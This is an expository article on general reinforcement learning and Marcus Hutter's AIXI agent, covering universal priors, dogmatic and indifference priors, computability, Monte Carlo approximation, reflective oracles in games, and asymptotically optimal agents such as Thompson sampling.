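# General reinforcement learning over full histories: AIXI and the work of Marcus Hutter's school

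## Histories, environments and the AIXI agent

General reinforcement learning, a branch of the theory of artificial intelligence, is the study of how an agent should act to collect reward when its surroundings may respond to everything that has happened so far and the agent does not know in advance how they respond. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded the field in 2000 by defining an idealized agent now called AIXI. AIXI starts from every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program can express, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and plans under the uncertainty that remains. No algorithm can compute its choices exactly, so it serves as a theoretical reference point. Hutter and his collaborators, among them Tor Lattimore, Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, study AIXI and its relatives to find out what acting well in an unknown world could mean with unlimited computing power.

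That question would not be trivial even with unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that exhaustive search would then solve chess, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, where even stating the problem precisely is hard.

### What the standard theory assumes

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most of its theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which what the agent receives next depends only on what it received last and the action it takes now. Most old Atari games fit this description if the last four screen frames are treated as a single input. Theorists usually also assume ergodicity, which means that whatever the agent does, it can expect to reach every state again in finite time, and so can recover from any mistake.

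The proofs depend on these assumptions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) cites a typical guarantee for ergodic MDPs, which is that after $t$ steps a good learning algorithm has forgone reward at most of the order of $dS\sqrt{At}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $d$ the number of steps needed, on average, to get from one state to another. The bound guarantees nothing if the environment has even one inescapable state, which makes $d$ infinite, or if it has infinitely many states, which makes $S$ infinite.

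Hutter's school drops three assumptions that, Leike argues, the real world constantly breaks: full observability (the agent needs no memory to act well), finitely many states, and ergodicity (the agent can recover from any mistake). A shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing at home, because the shelves do not show it. A player who loses an Atari game can start the same game again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing more. Another reason to drop the Markov property is that a learning agent's behaviour depends on its whole past, so an MDP cannot model a second learner as part of the environment.

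The school still makes the large assumption that the true environment belongs to a countable class of candidates, written $\mathcal{M}$. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves from this assumption alone that its agent learns to act well. The usual choice for $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of all computable environments. Leike defends that choice by noting that current physical theories are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only finite information. A second, less conspicuous assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and inputs. This suits a chess program but is false of a robot, whose computer is part of the world the robot acts on.

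### One cycle of interaction

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. For a robot, the actions are motor commands and outgoing data, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

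The history before step $t$ is the full record

$$h_{<t}=a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ gives each history a probability distribution over the next action, $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ gives each history and next action a probability distribution over the next percept, $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Together they fix the probability of any history:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

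An MDP is the special case in which $\nu$ ignores all of $h_{<t}$ except the last observation. In the general case the whole history serves as the state, and because every cycle makes the history longer, no state ever occurs twice. Algorithms for MDPs learn by returning to the same state many times and averaging the results. A general agent cannot do this, so whatever it carries over from one situation to another has to come from its assumptions about which environments are plausible.

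Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so the theory weights them with a discount function $\gamma_t\ge 0$ whose total is finite. Write $\Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, given a history, is the expected discounted future reward as a share of that remaining weight:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big].$$

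A policy's value always lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest that any policy attains, and a policy that attains it after every history is optimal for $\nu$. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2014 that an optimal policy exists for every environment under the conditions above.

An example from Hutter shows what goes wrong without discounting. Suppose that $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work earn $l$ days of holiday, and that only holidays bring reward. An agent with a known finite lifetime does best to work first and then take one long holiday until the end. An immortal agent that does not discount can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it works forever and receives no reward.

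How far ahead a discounting agent has to look is its effective horizon, the number of steps that carries all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Under geometric discounting with $\gamma_t=0.9^t$, the share of weight left after $k$ steps is $0.9^k$, which is about 5.2% at 28 steps and 4.7% at 29. The next 29 steps therefore carry at least 95% of the weight, whatever the agent's age. With weights $1/t^2$, the 5% horizon grows with age and is roughly $19t$, so an agent at step 100 must take about the next 1,900 steps into account. Because rewards never exceed 1, cutting off the calculation at the effective horizon changes a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$.

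### Building AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's proposal for how an agent should act when it does not know the true environment $\mu$. An agent that knew $\mu$ would follow the optimal policy for it.

The construction begins with a list of all computable environments. No procedure can separate the programs that always return a percept from those that eventually stop, so Hutter's list includes both. For some entries, the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that no percept comes. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a semimeasure.

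Each environment $\nu$ on the list then receives a prior weight

$$w(\nu)=2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This is the universal prior. An environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight, which is Occam's razor in numerical form, but no computable environment starts at zero. The lengths depend on the programming language, or strictly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

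Averaging the environments with these weights produces the Bayesian mixture $\xi$. Let $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ stand for the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1\ldots e_{t-1}$ when it receives the actions $a_1\ldots a_{t-1}$. Then

$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}).$$

As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights:

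$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t})=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

If one environment gave the latest percept a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the ratio of the first environment's posterior weight to the second's triples. The weight of a deterministic environment that predicted a different percept falls to zero and stays there. The mixture predicts the next percept by averaging the candidate environments' predictions, weighted by their current posterior weights.

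The last step is planning. AIXI treats the mixture as if it were the real environment and follows a policy that is optimal in it:

$$\pi_\xi^*\in\arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi .$$

After each history, AIXI takes an action $a$ that maximizes $V_\xi^*(h_{<t}a)$, the best value attainable in the mixture after taking $a$. AIXI has no separate rule for when to explore. An action that may bring useful information scores higher in the mixture because the plan includes what the agent would do after each possible response from the environment.

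Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps without discounting:

$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, $q$ is a program for a deterministic environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length. The innermost sum adds the weights of all programs that reproduce the percepts so far and one imagined continuation, so programs that contradict the history contribute nothing. The formula multiplies this total by the reward along the continuation. The remaining operations alternate between averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions, because a later action may depend on the percepts before it. Noisy environments need no separate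 treatment, since each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

### Where the theory came from

AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s, finds the best policy when the environment is known. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from 1964, uses the universal prior to predict sequences from an unknown source. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the source $\mu$ is computable, the total expected squared prediction error over all time stays below about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Solomonoff's predictor does not act on its environment. Hutter added actions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in April 2000, followed that December by *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial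 Intelligence* (2005) set out the full theory. From 2010 on, Orseau showed that AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally, and designed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Lattimore's doctoral thesis of 2013 and Leike's of 2016 rebuilt much of the theory around such failures and their remedies. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, put small demonstrations of these agents on a website. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turned two decades of results into a textbook for undergraduates. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence.

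### A trap

Without the ergodicity assumption, an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake. The following example adapts Hutter's "HeavenHell", with numbers chosen for illustration. An agent goes left or right at the first step, and nothing it does afterwards affects its reward. In environment A, going left gives reward 1 forever and going right gives reward 0 forever. In environment B, these rewards are swapped. The agent's prior gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4.

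In the mixture, going left is worth $0.6\times1+0.4\times0=0.6$ and going right is worth 0.4, so the Bayesian agent goes left. If A is the true environment, the agent collects the maximum reward. If B is, the first percept brings reward 0, which is impossible in A, and the posterior weight of B jumps to 1. The agent then has a perfect model of its environment but can no longer earn any reward.

A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has value $p$ in A and $1-p$ in B, so no policy can exceed one half in both, and tossing a fair coin still loses everything half the time. The agent cannot investigate first, because the only experiment available is the irreversible choice itself. Irreversibility alone causes the problem. Memory and hidden information play no part, since both environments are small, fully observable MDPs. The prior determines whether the agent goes left or right, and with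 the two weights exchanged the same agent would go right.

Acting can be much harder than predicting, even where no trap exists. Hutter considers environments in which one action out of a large number $N$ always earns reward 1 and all the others earn 0. An example is a lock with $2^{20}$ codes, about a million. Whatever order the agent tries the codes in, it fails $N-1$ times if the right one comes last. A typical code takes only about 20 bits to describe, and a Solomonoff predictor would make a number of errors roughly proportional to 20 on a deterministic sequence of that complexity. The agent can do so much worse because each wrong code rules out only one candidate, whereas a wrong prediction removes about half of the remaining weight.

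So no agent can do as well in every environment as one that knew that environment from the start. Hutter proposed a weaker standard, which later work developed into asymptotic optimality. It compares the agent at each step with the best that is still possible from the history it has reached. The agent that went left in environment B meets this standard from the second step on, because every policy earns no reward from there.

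## How AIXI depends on its prior and why it cannot be computed

AIXI is defined to maximize expected reward under its own prior, but this doesn't guarantee that it will do well in the environment it faces. In 2002 Hutter proved two theorems that seemed to support the idea that it would, one about Pareto optimality and one about what he called self-optimizing policies. Both theorems are correct, but neither shows that AIXI does well in the class of all computable environments.

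### Two early guarantees

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. AIXI has this property because it maximizes a weighted average of its values in all environments, and every weight is positive. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in one would have a higher average, which is impossible.

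*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$. Some environment reproduces the percepts of $h'$ and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. There $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial in much smaller classes of environments.

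The self-optimizing theorem concerns average reward per step, counted from the first step. If a single policy approaches the best possible average in every environment of a class as its lifetime grows, then the Bayesian agent for that class does too. Ergodic MDPs meet this condition, and a Bayesian agent for them approaches the optimal value if its effective horizon grows without bound. The class of all computable environments fails the condition because it contains both versions of the trap described above, and no policy does well in both.

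One guarantee about prediction does carry over to the full class. While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. The guarantee does not extend to actions AIXI never takes, so its estimates of their value can stay wrong forever.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turned this gap into a general construction. Pick any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, any universal mixture $\xi$, and a small number $\varepsilon>0$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Then form a new mixture that gives $\nu$ a large extra weight:

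$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This is still a legitimate universal mixture, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components assign the same probability to everything it sees. No observation can therefore shift weight from one to the other, and the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. At each step the agent compares two prospects. If it continues with $\pi$, it can expect at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, because the two components also agree about the rewards. If it departs, $\nu$ contributes nothing and $\xi$ contributes at most its own share of the weight, so the value is at most

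$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon .$$

Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal choice whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the punishing environment has about 91% of the weight, so any departure from $\pi$ is worth at most 0.091. The agent will stay with $\pi$ if it expects a value of 0.11 from it, even if a policy worth 0.9 is available.

The agent can thus fail at easy tasks. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The agent then keeps following $\pi$ and averages one third, although random guessing would average one half. A dogmatic prior can also keep it on a poor slot machine or in a loop of an MDP, as long as the rewards do not come too close to zero. An agent that maximizes only the next reward avoids this failure in the prediction task because it gives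 no weight to later punishment.

Pure prediction is far less sensitive to the prior. Changing the universal Turing machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, and therefore the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's errors, by at most a constant. The predictor also observes the correct next symbol even when its prediction was wrong, whereas an agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. A prior that discourages an action therefore also keeps the agent from observing the evidence that would correct that prior.

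Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" universal machine, which would be needed to rule out the dogmatic prior as contrived. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he sought does not exist. Hutter had suggested requiring a short compiler between the chosen machine and a reference machine, where a compiler is the extra code needed to run one machine's programs on the other. The dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, which is only about ten for $\varepsilon=0.001$. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the reference machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, so it can still be short if the dogma is simple. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

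For an agent with a known lifetime of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter built an "indifference prior" under which every policy is optimal. The prior uses a universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all keys, the percepts do not depend on the actions. Running an ordinary program on this machine takes $m$ extra bits, so the machine is easy to rule out as unnatural when the lifetime is long.

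### A measure of intelligence that depends on the machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure, in the discounted form that Leike and Hutter use, is the policy's average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi ,$$

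with all values taken at the start, before any history. AIXI has the highest possible score because maximizing this quantity is how Hutter defined it. The score therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

The ranking of agents also changes with the prior. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built with a suitable dogmatic prior comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score under the original prior. One can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment where the agent's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. The agent then scores close to 0 and some of its rivals close to 1. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost as high as possible under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence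 that holds only with respect to a chosen machine.

*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, still places AIXI at the upper end of the intelligence scale. This is formally consistent with AIXI's dependence on its prior, because the paper claims only that no agent achieves a higher expected reward *under this prior*. It also says that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. Such data could weaken a dogmatic prior if they showed what happens after the agent departs from its policy, but more data gathered while following the policy would change nothing. The upper end of the scale is well defined once a machine is chosen, although two machines can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. The paper uses the score to give informal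 notions of machine intelligence some grounding, and does not apply it literally to existing systems.

### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent can also give up too early with an unremarkable prior and without any threat of punishment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 1/2. The uncertain action pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on, or else it never pays. The agent gives "never pays" a prior weight of 1/2 and each starting step $i=0,1,2,\ldots$ a weight of

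$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)} .$$

Its discount factor is 0.9, so the current step carries 10% of the remaining weight.

At step 0 the agent should explore. With probability 1/4 the uncertain action already pays, and the agent can then collect 1 forever. With probability 3/4 it loses one step's reward and can return to the safe action for good. A single test is therefore worth

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

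while never testing is worth 0.5.

Suppose now that the agent tests at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a combined prior weight of only 1/204, so the posterior weight of "never pays" is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/204}=\frac{102}{103}.$$

Even if the agent could count on reward 1 forever in all the remaining cases, another test would be worth at most

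$$\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. The agent never tests again. The safe action pays the same under every hypothesis, so nothing it sees afterwards can change its mind. If the uncertain action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent goes on collecting half of what it could have. The figure of 100 steps is generous, too: by the same arithmetic, a failed test at step 9 is already enough to end exploration.

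In this environment, the agent loses one reward when a test fails, and a failed test can never trap it. It stops testing because it discounts future rewards, so it gains too little from a discovery that is probably far off or will never come. The decision is correct by the agent's own standard, and Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable in a world where exploring can destroy the agent. But the agent is not asymptotically optimal, and Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments either.

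### How far AIXI is from computable

Logicians distinguish several levels of computability, so calling AIXI incomputable does not specify how incomputable it is. Some real numbers are computable, meaning that a program can calculate them to any desired precision. Others are only lower semicomputable. A program can approach them from below with ever better guesses, but there is no way to tell how much is still missing. Still others are only limit-computable. A program's guesses converge to them but may move up and down along the way, and no one can tell at any point how close the guesses are.

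The universal mixture is lower semicomputable, since a program can approximate it from below by running more and more environment programs for longer and adding up their contributions. But to plan, AIXI needs the probability of the next percept given the history, which is a ratio of two such sums. The approximations to the numerator and denominator both rise, but their ratio can rise or fall, so the true ratio is only limit-computable.

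Choosing the best action adds another difficulty. The guesses eventually show which of two actions is better unless their values are exactly equal, in which case the guesses may keep changing places forever and the program never settles on an action. Leike proved that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable, but that versions whose value falls short of the optimum by at most $\varepsilon$ are, because they may keep either of two actions that are nearly equally good. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that the exact agent may be a full level harder to compute, so that even the guesses would require solving the halting problem (deciding which programs eventually stop).

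Computable policies can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter measure. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a finite table and do anything afterwards. If $k$ exceeds the effective horizon, the program scores almost the same as AIXI. Such a table exists for every $k$, but no general procedure can produce it.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

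In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI. A longer journal article followed in 2011. They replaced both of AIXI's incomputable parts. Instead of all programs, their agent considers prediction suffix trees, which are simple models that predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a chosen depth $D$, giving larger trees less weight. There are roughly $2^{2^D}$ of these trees, but the number of operations needed for each bit is only proportional to $D$.

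To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this model instead of examining every one. It mostly samples actions that have looked good so far, but tries the others often enough to correct its estimates. The model updates along each sampled future, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn on the way.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on seven small problems without telling it the rules. In six of them the best attainable reward was known, and the agent reached it or came very close:

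| Problem | What the agent had to learn | Cycles of experience | Search per action |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese Maze | find a goal among places that look alike | 50,000 | 0.9 s |
| Tiger | choose a door after unreliable hints | 50,000 | 10.8 s |
| 4×4 grid | find a goal without informative observations | 25,000 | 0.7 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | beat an opponent that moves at random | 500,000 | 8.4 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | exploit a predictable opponent | 1,000,000 | 4.8 s |
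| Kuhn poker | play a tiny poker game against an optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 1.5 s |

The seventh was a version of Pacman in which the agent saw only part of the maze. The agent improved steadily but did not play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, an earlier algorithm called Active-LZ had still not reached the optimum after 100 million cycles, a hundred times as many as this agent needed.

These results show that AIXI's two components can work together in a real program. They provide less evidence about how AIXI explores, because Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions during training, at a decreasing rate. The main limitation was the restricted model class. As they acknowledged, a suffix tree of bounded depth cannot cope with camera images or sound.

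Later researchers mostly used the planner as a research tool. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, for instance, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) ran it with a planning horizon of six steps to compare exploration strategies in grids of 100 and 400 cells. No approximation of this kind has become a general-purpose system. *From AGI to ASI* describes the known algorithms as impractical and acknowledges that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. It draws a looser connection to large language models, since training a network to predict a vast and varied body of text can count as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction, to which one could then add planning. How closely today's agents fit that description is an open question.

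### When the environment contains other agents

AIXI considers only environments that are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so its hypotheses exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI. In such an environment, AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict what it sees. More time or data does not help, because its prior gives the true environment no weight.

Game theorists met the same difficulty in 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to uncertainty about that class. The class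 of computable strategies is not enough, because a best response to a mixture of all of them may not be computable. Some small classes do contain these best responses, but they cover few of the strategies a player might meet. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed date and defect forever once anyone has defected. A best response to uncertainty about that date is another strategy of the same kind.

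Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, make a much larger class possible. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program outputs $\alpha$ with probability greater than $p$, where the program may itself consult the oracle. It answers correctly unless the probability equals $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

That freedom removes the usual paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output $\alpha$ with probability above one half, then outputs $\alpha$ only if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be false, because the program would never output $\alpha$ after a yes and always output it after a no. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.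 The oracle also assigns outputs to programs that would otherwise run forever, so the output probabilities sum to one, whereas those of a semimeasure can sum to less.

Now let both the agent and its candidate environments consult the same oracle. To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent constructs a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[V_\nu^*(h\alpha)-V_\nu^*(h\beta)+1\big]$$

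and asks whether this exceeds one half. The answer identifies the better action. If the two are equally good, the oracle may pick either, so the ties that make exact AIXI so hard to compute do no harm. The optimal policy thus belongs to the same class as the strategies it has to predict, and an AIXI built this way can have other agents like itself among its hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so this reflective AIXI is too, which is more than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an underappreciated approach and compare it with joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions together with its percepts.

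*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses this class to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It proves that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's strategies, eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomize.

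Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no rich class could have these properties. One assumes that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing one might take. The oracle class breaks this assumption because it contains a strategy that works through a list of the class's programs and, at step $t$, takes a different action from the $t$-th program if that program is deterministic. Every deterministic member therefore takes, at some step, an action that this strategy never takes there. Another theorem applies to games with a small random amount added to each payoff, so that two actions almost never have exactly equal value and rational players stop randomizing. The proof for the oracle class relies on exact ties and does not cover such payoffs. It also requires all players to share one oracle, an assumption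 that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real-world players.

They also treat games in which the players do not know the rules and may not even know that other players exist. For every computable game and every $\varepsilon>0$, there are limit-computable strategies under which the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein had already proved this in the 2016 conference version. The result does not hold for Bayesian players in general, who may judge exploration too dangerous and never learn the game. The strategies in the proof use Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws one environment from the posterior and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

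## Agents that learn to act optimally in the limit

AIXI can settle on a poor action and never revise that choice, so Hutter's collaborators looked for agents that cannot. They judge an agent by the gap

$$\Delta_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

between the best value attainable in the true environment $\mu$ and the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$. An asymptotically optimal agent closes this gap over time in every environment of a class. Both values start from the history the agent has already reached, so an agent caught in the trap described earlier has a gap of zero. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, regard this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in non-ergodic environments.

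### Three kinds of convergence

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap $\Delta_t$ to go to zero with probability one. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap $\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[\Delta_t]$ to go to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires the running average $\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\Delta_t$ to go to zero with probability one. Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

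Leike and colleagues give an example with two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays. A policy plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.1 at each of those steps. The steps become so rare that the gap's average over time still goes to zero, so the policy is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean.

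For the opposite case, suppose that at step $2^n$ a policy switches, with probability $1/n$, to the bad machine until step $2^{n+1}$. The chance of being in a bad phase falls to zero, so the policy is optimal in mean. But bad phases keep recurring, and each one is long enough to raise the lifetime average back to about one half.

### The impossibility theorem of 2011

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their argument, illustrated here with a discount factor of 0.9, uses an environment $\mu$ where going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0. The next three steps carry 27% of the remaining discount weight, so a policy that is about to go down three times in a row has a value at least 0.135 below optimal. A strongly optimal policy must therefore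 never go down three times in a row after some step $T$.

Let environment $\nu$ be the same as $\mu$, except that after step $T$ a third consecutive move down earns a reward of 1, as does every later move down. The policy receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it never makes a third consecutive move down and its value stays at 1/2 or less. Always moving down has value $0.9^2=0.81$, so the gap in $\nu$ never falls below 0.31.

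The proof needs a last step $T$, and a policy that acts at random may not have one. Suppose a policy goes down with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, independently of its other choices. The loss from these moves tends to zero, but the chance of three in a row is about $1/t$. Since the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\ldots$ diverges, the policy completes the three-move experiment infinitely often.

No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because some environment runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 only for an action the policy does not choose. Cohen and colleagues note that a similar construction rules out strong optimality for computable random policies.

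How much deterministic policies can achieve depends on the discounting. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$. With these weights, the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so an experiment that starts at step $t$ may have to run until step $2t$. If a policy keeps making such experiments, it loses a fixed share of its lifetime average each time, but if it stops, it may miss a reward that it could reach only through such an experiment.

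They constructed a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, under which the horizon stays constant. The agent acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits the history. At step $t$, it has a $1/t$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. A burst that starts at step one million lasts about 14 steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the fraction of time the agent spends on them tends to zero.

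Later agents explore in other ways, and their proofs need different assumptions:

| Agent | Form of optimality | Environments | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts (2011) | weak | deterministic and computable | geometric |
| Optimistic agents (2012) | strong, with high probability if the environment is random | finite or compact classes | geometric |
| BayesExp (2013) | weak | any countable class | horizon grows more slowly than age |
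| Thompson sampling (2016) | in mean | any countable class | any with a finite total |
| Inq (2019) | strong | any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | bounded horizon |
| AIQI (2026) | strong, up to a tolerance | any class for which its predictor has a grain of truth | geometric or faster |

### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampler draws one environment $\rho$ from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The share of discount weight beyond the horizon shrinks towards zero over time.

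The Bayesian agent described earlier gave up on an uncertain action after a failed test at step 100. A Thompson sampler with the same prior will eventually test the action again. By step 1,000, the hypotheses that the action began to yield reward between steps 101 and 1,000 have about 0.9% of the posterior probability, and each new draw has at least that chance of making the agent retest the action.

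The proof by Leike and colleagues starts from the fact that, with probability one, all the posterior weights converge and the weight of the true environment does not go to zero. After some time, nearly all the weight therefore lies on a finite set of environments whose weights stay above some positive number $w_{\min}$. Their predictions of what the agent will observe if it follows its policy must converge, because lasting differences would shift weight between the environments.

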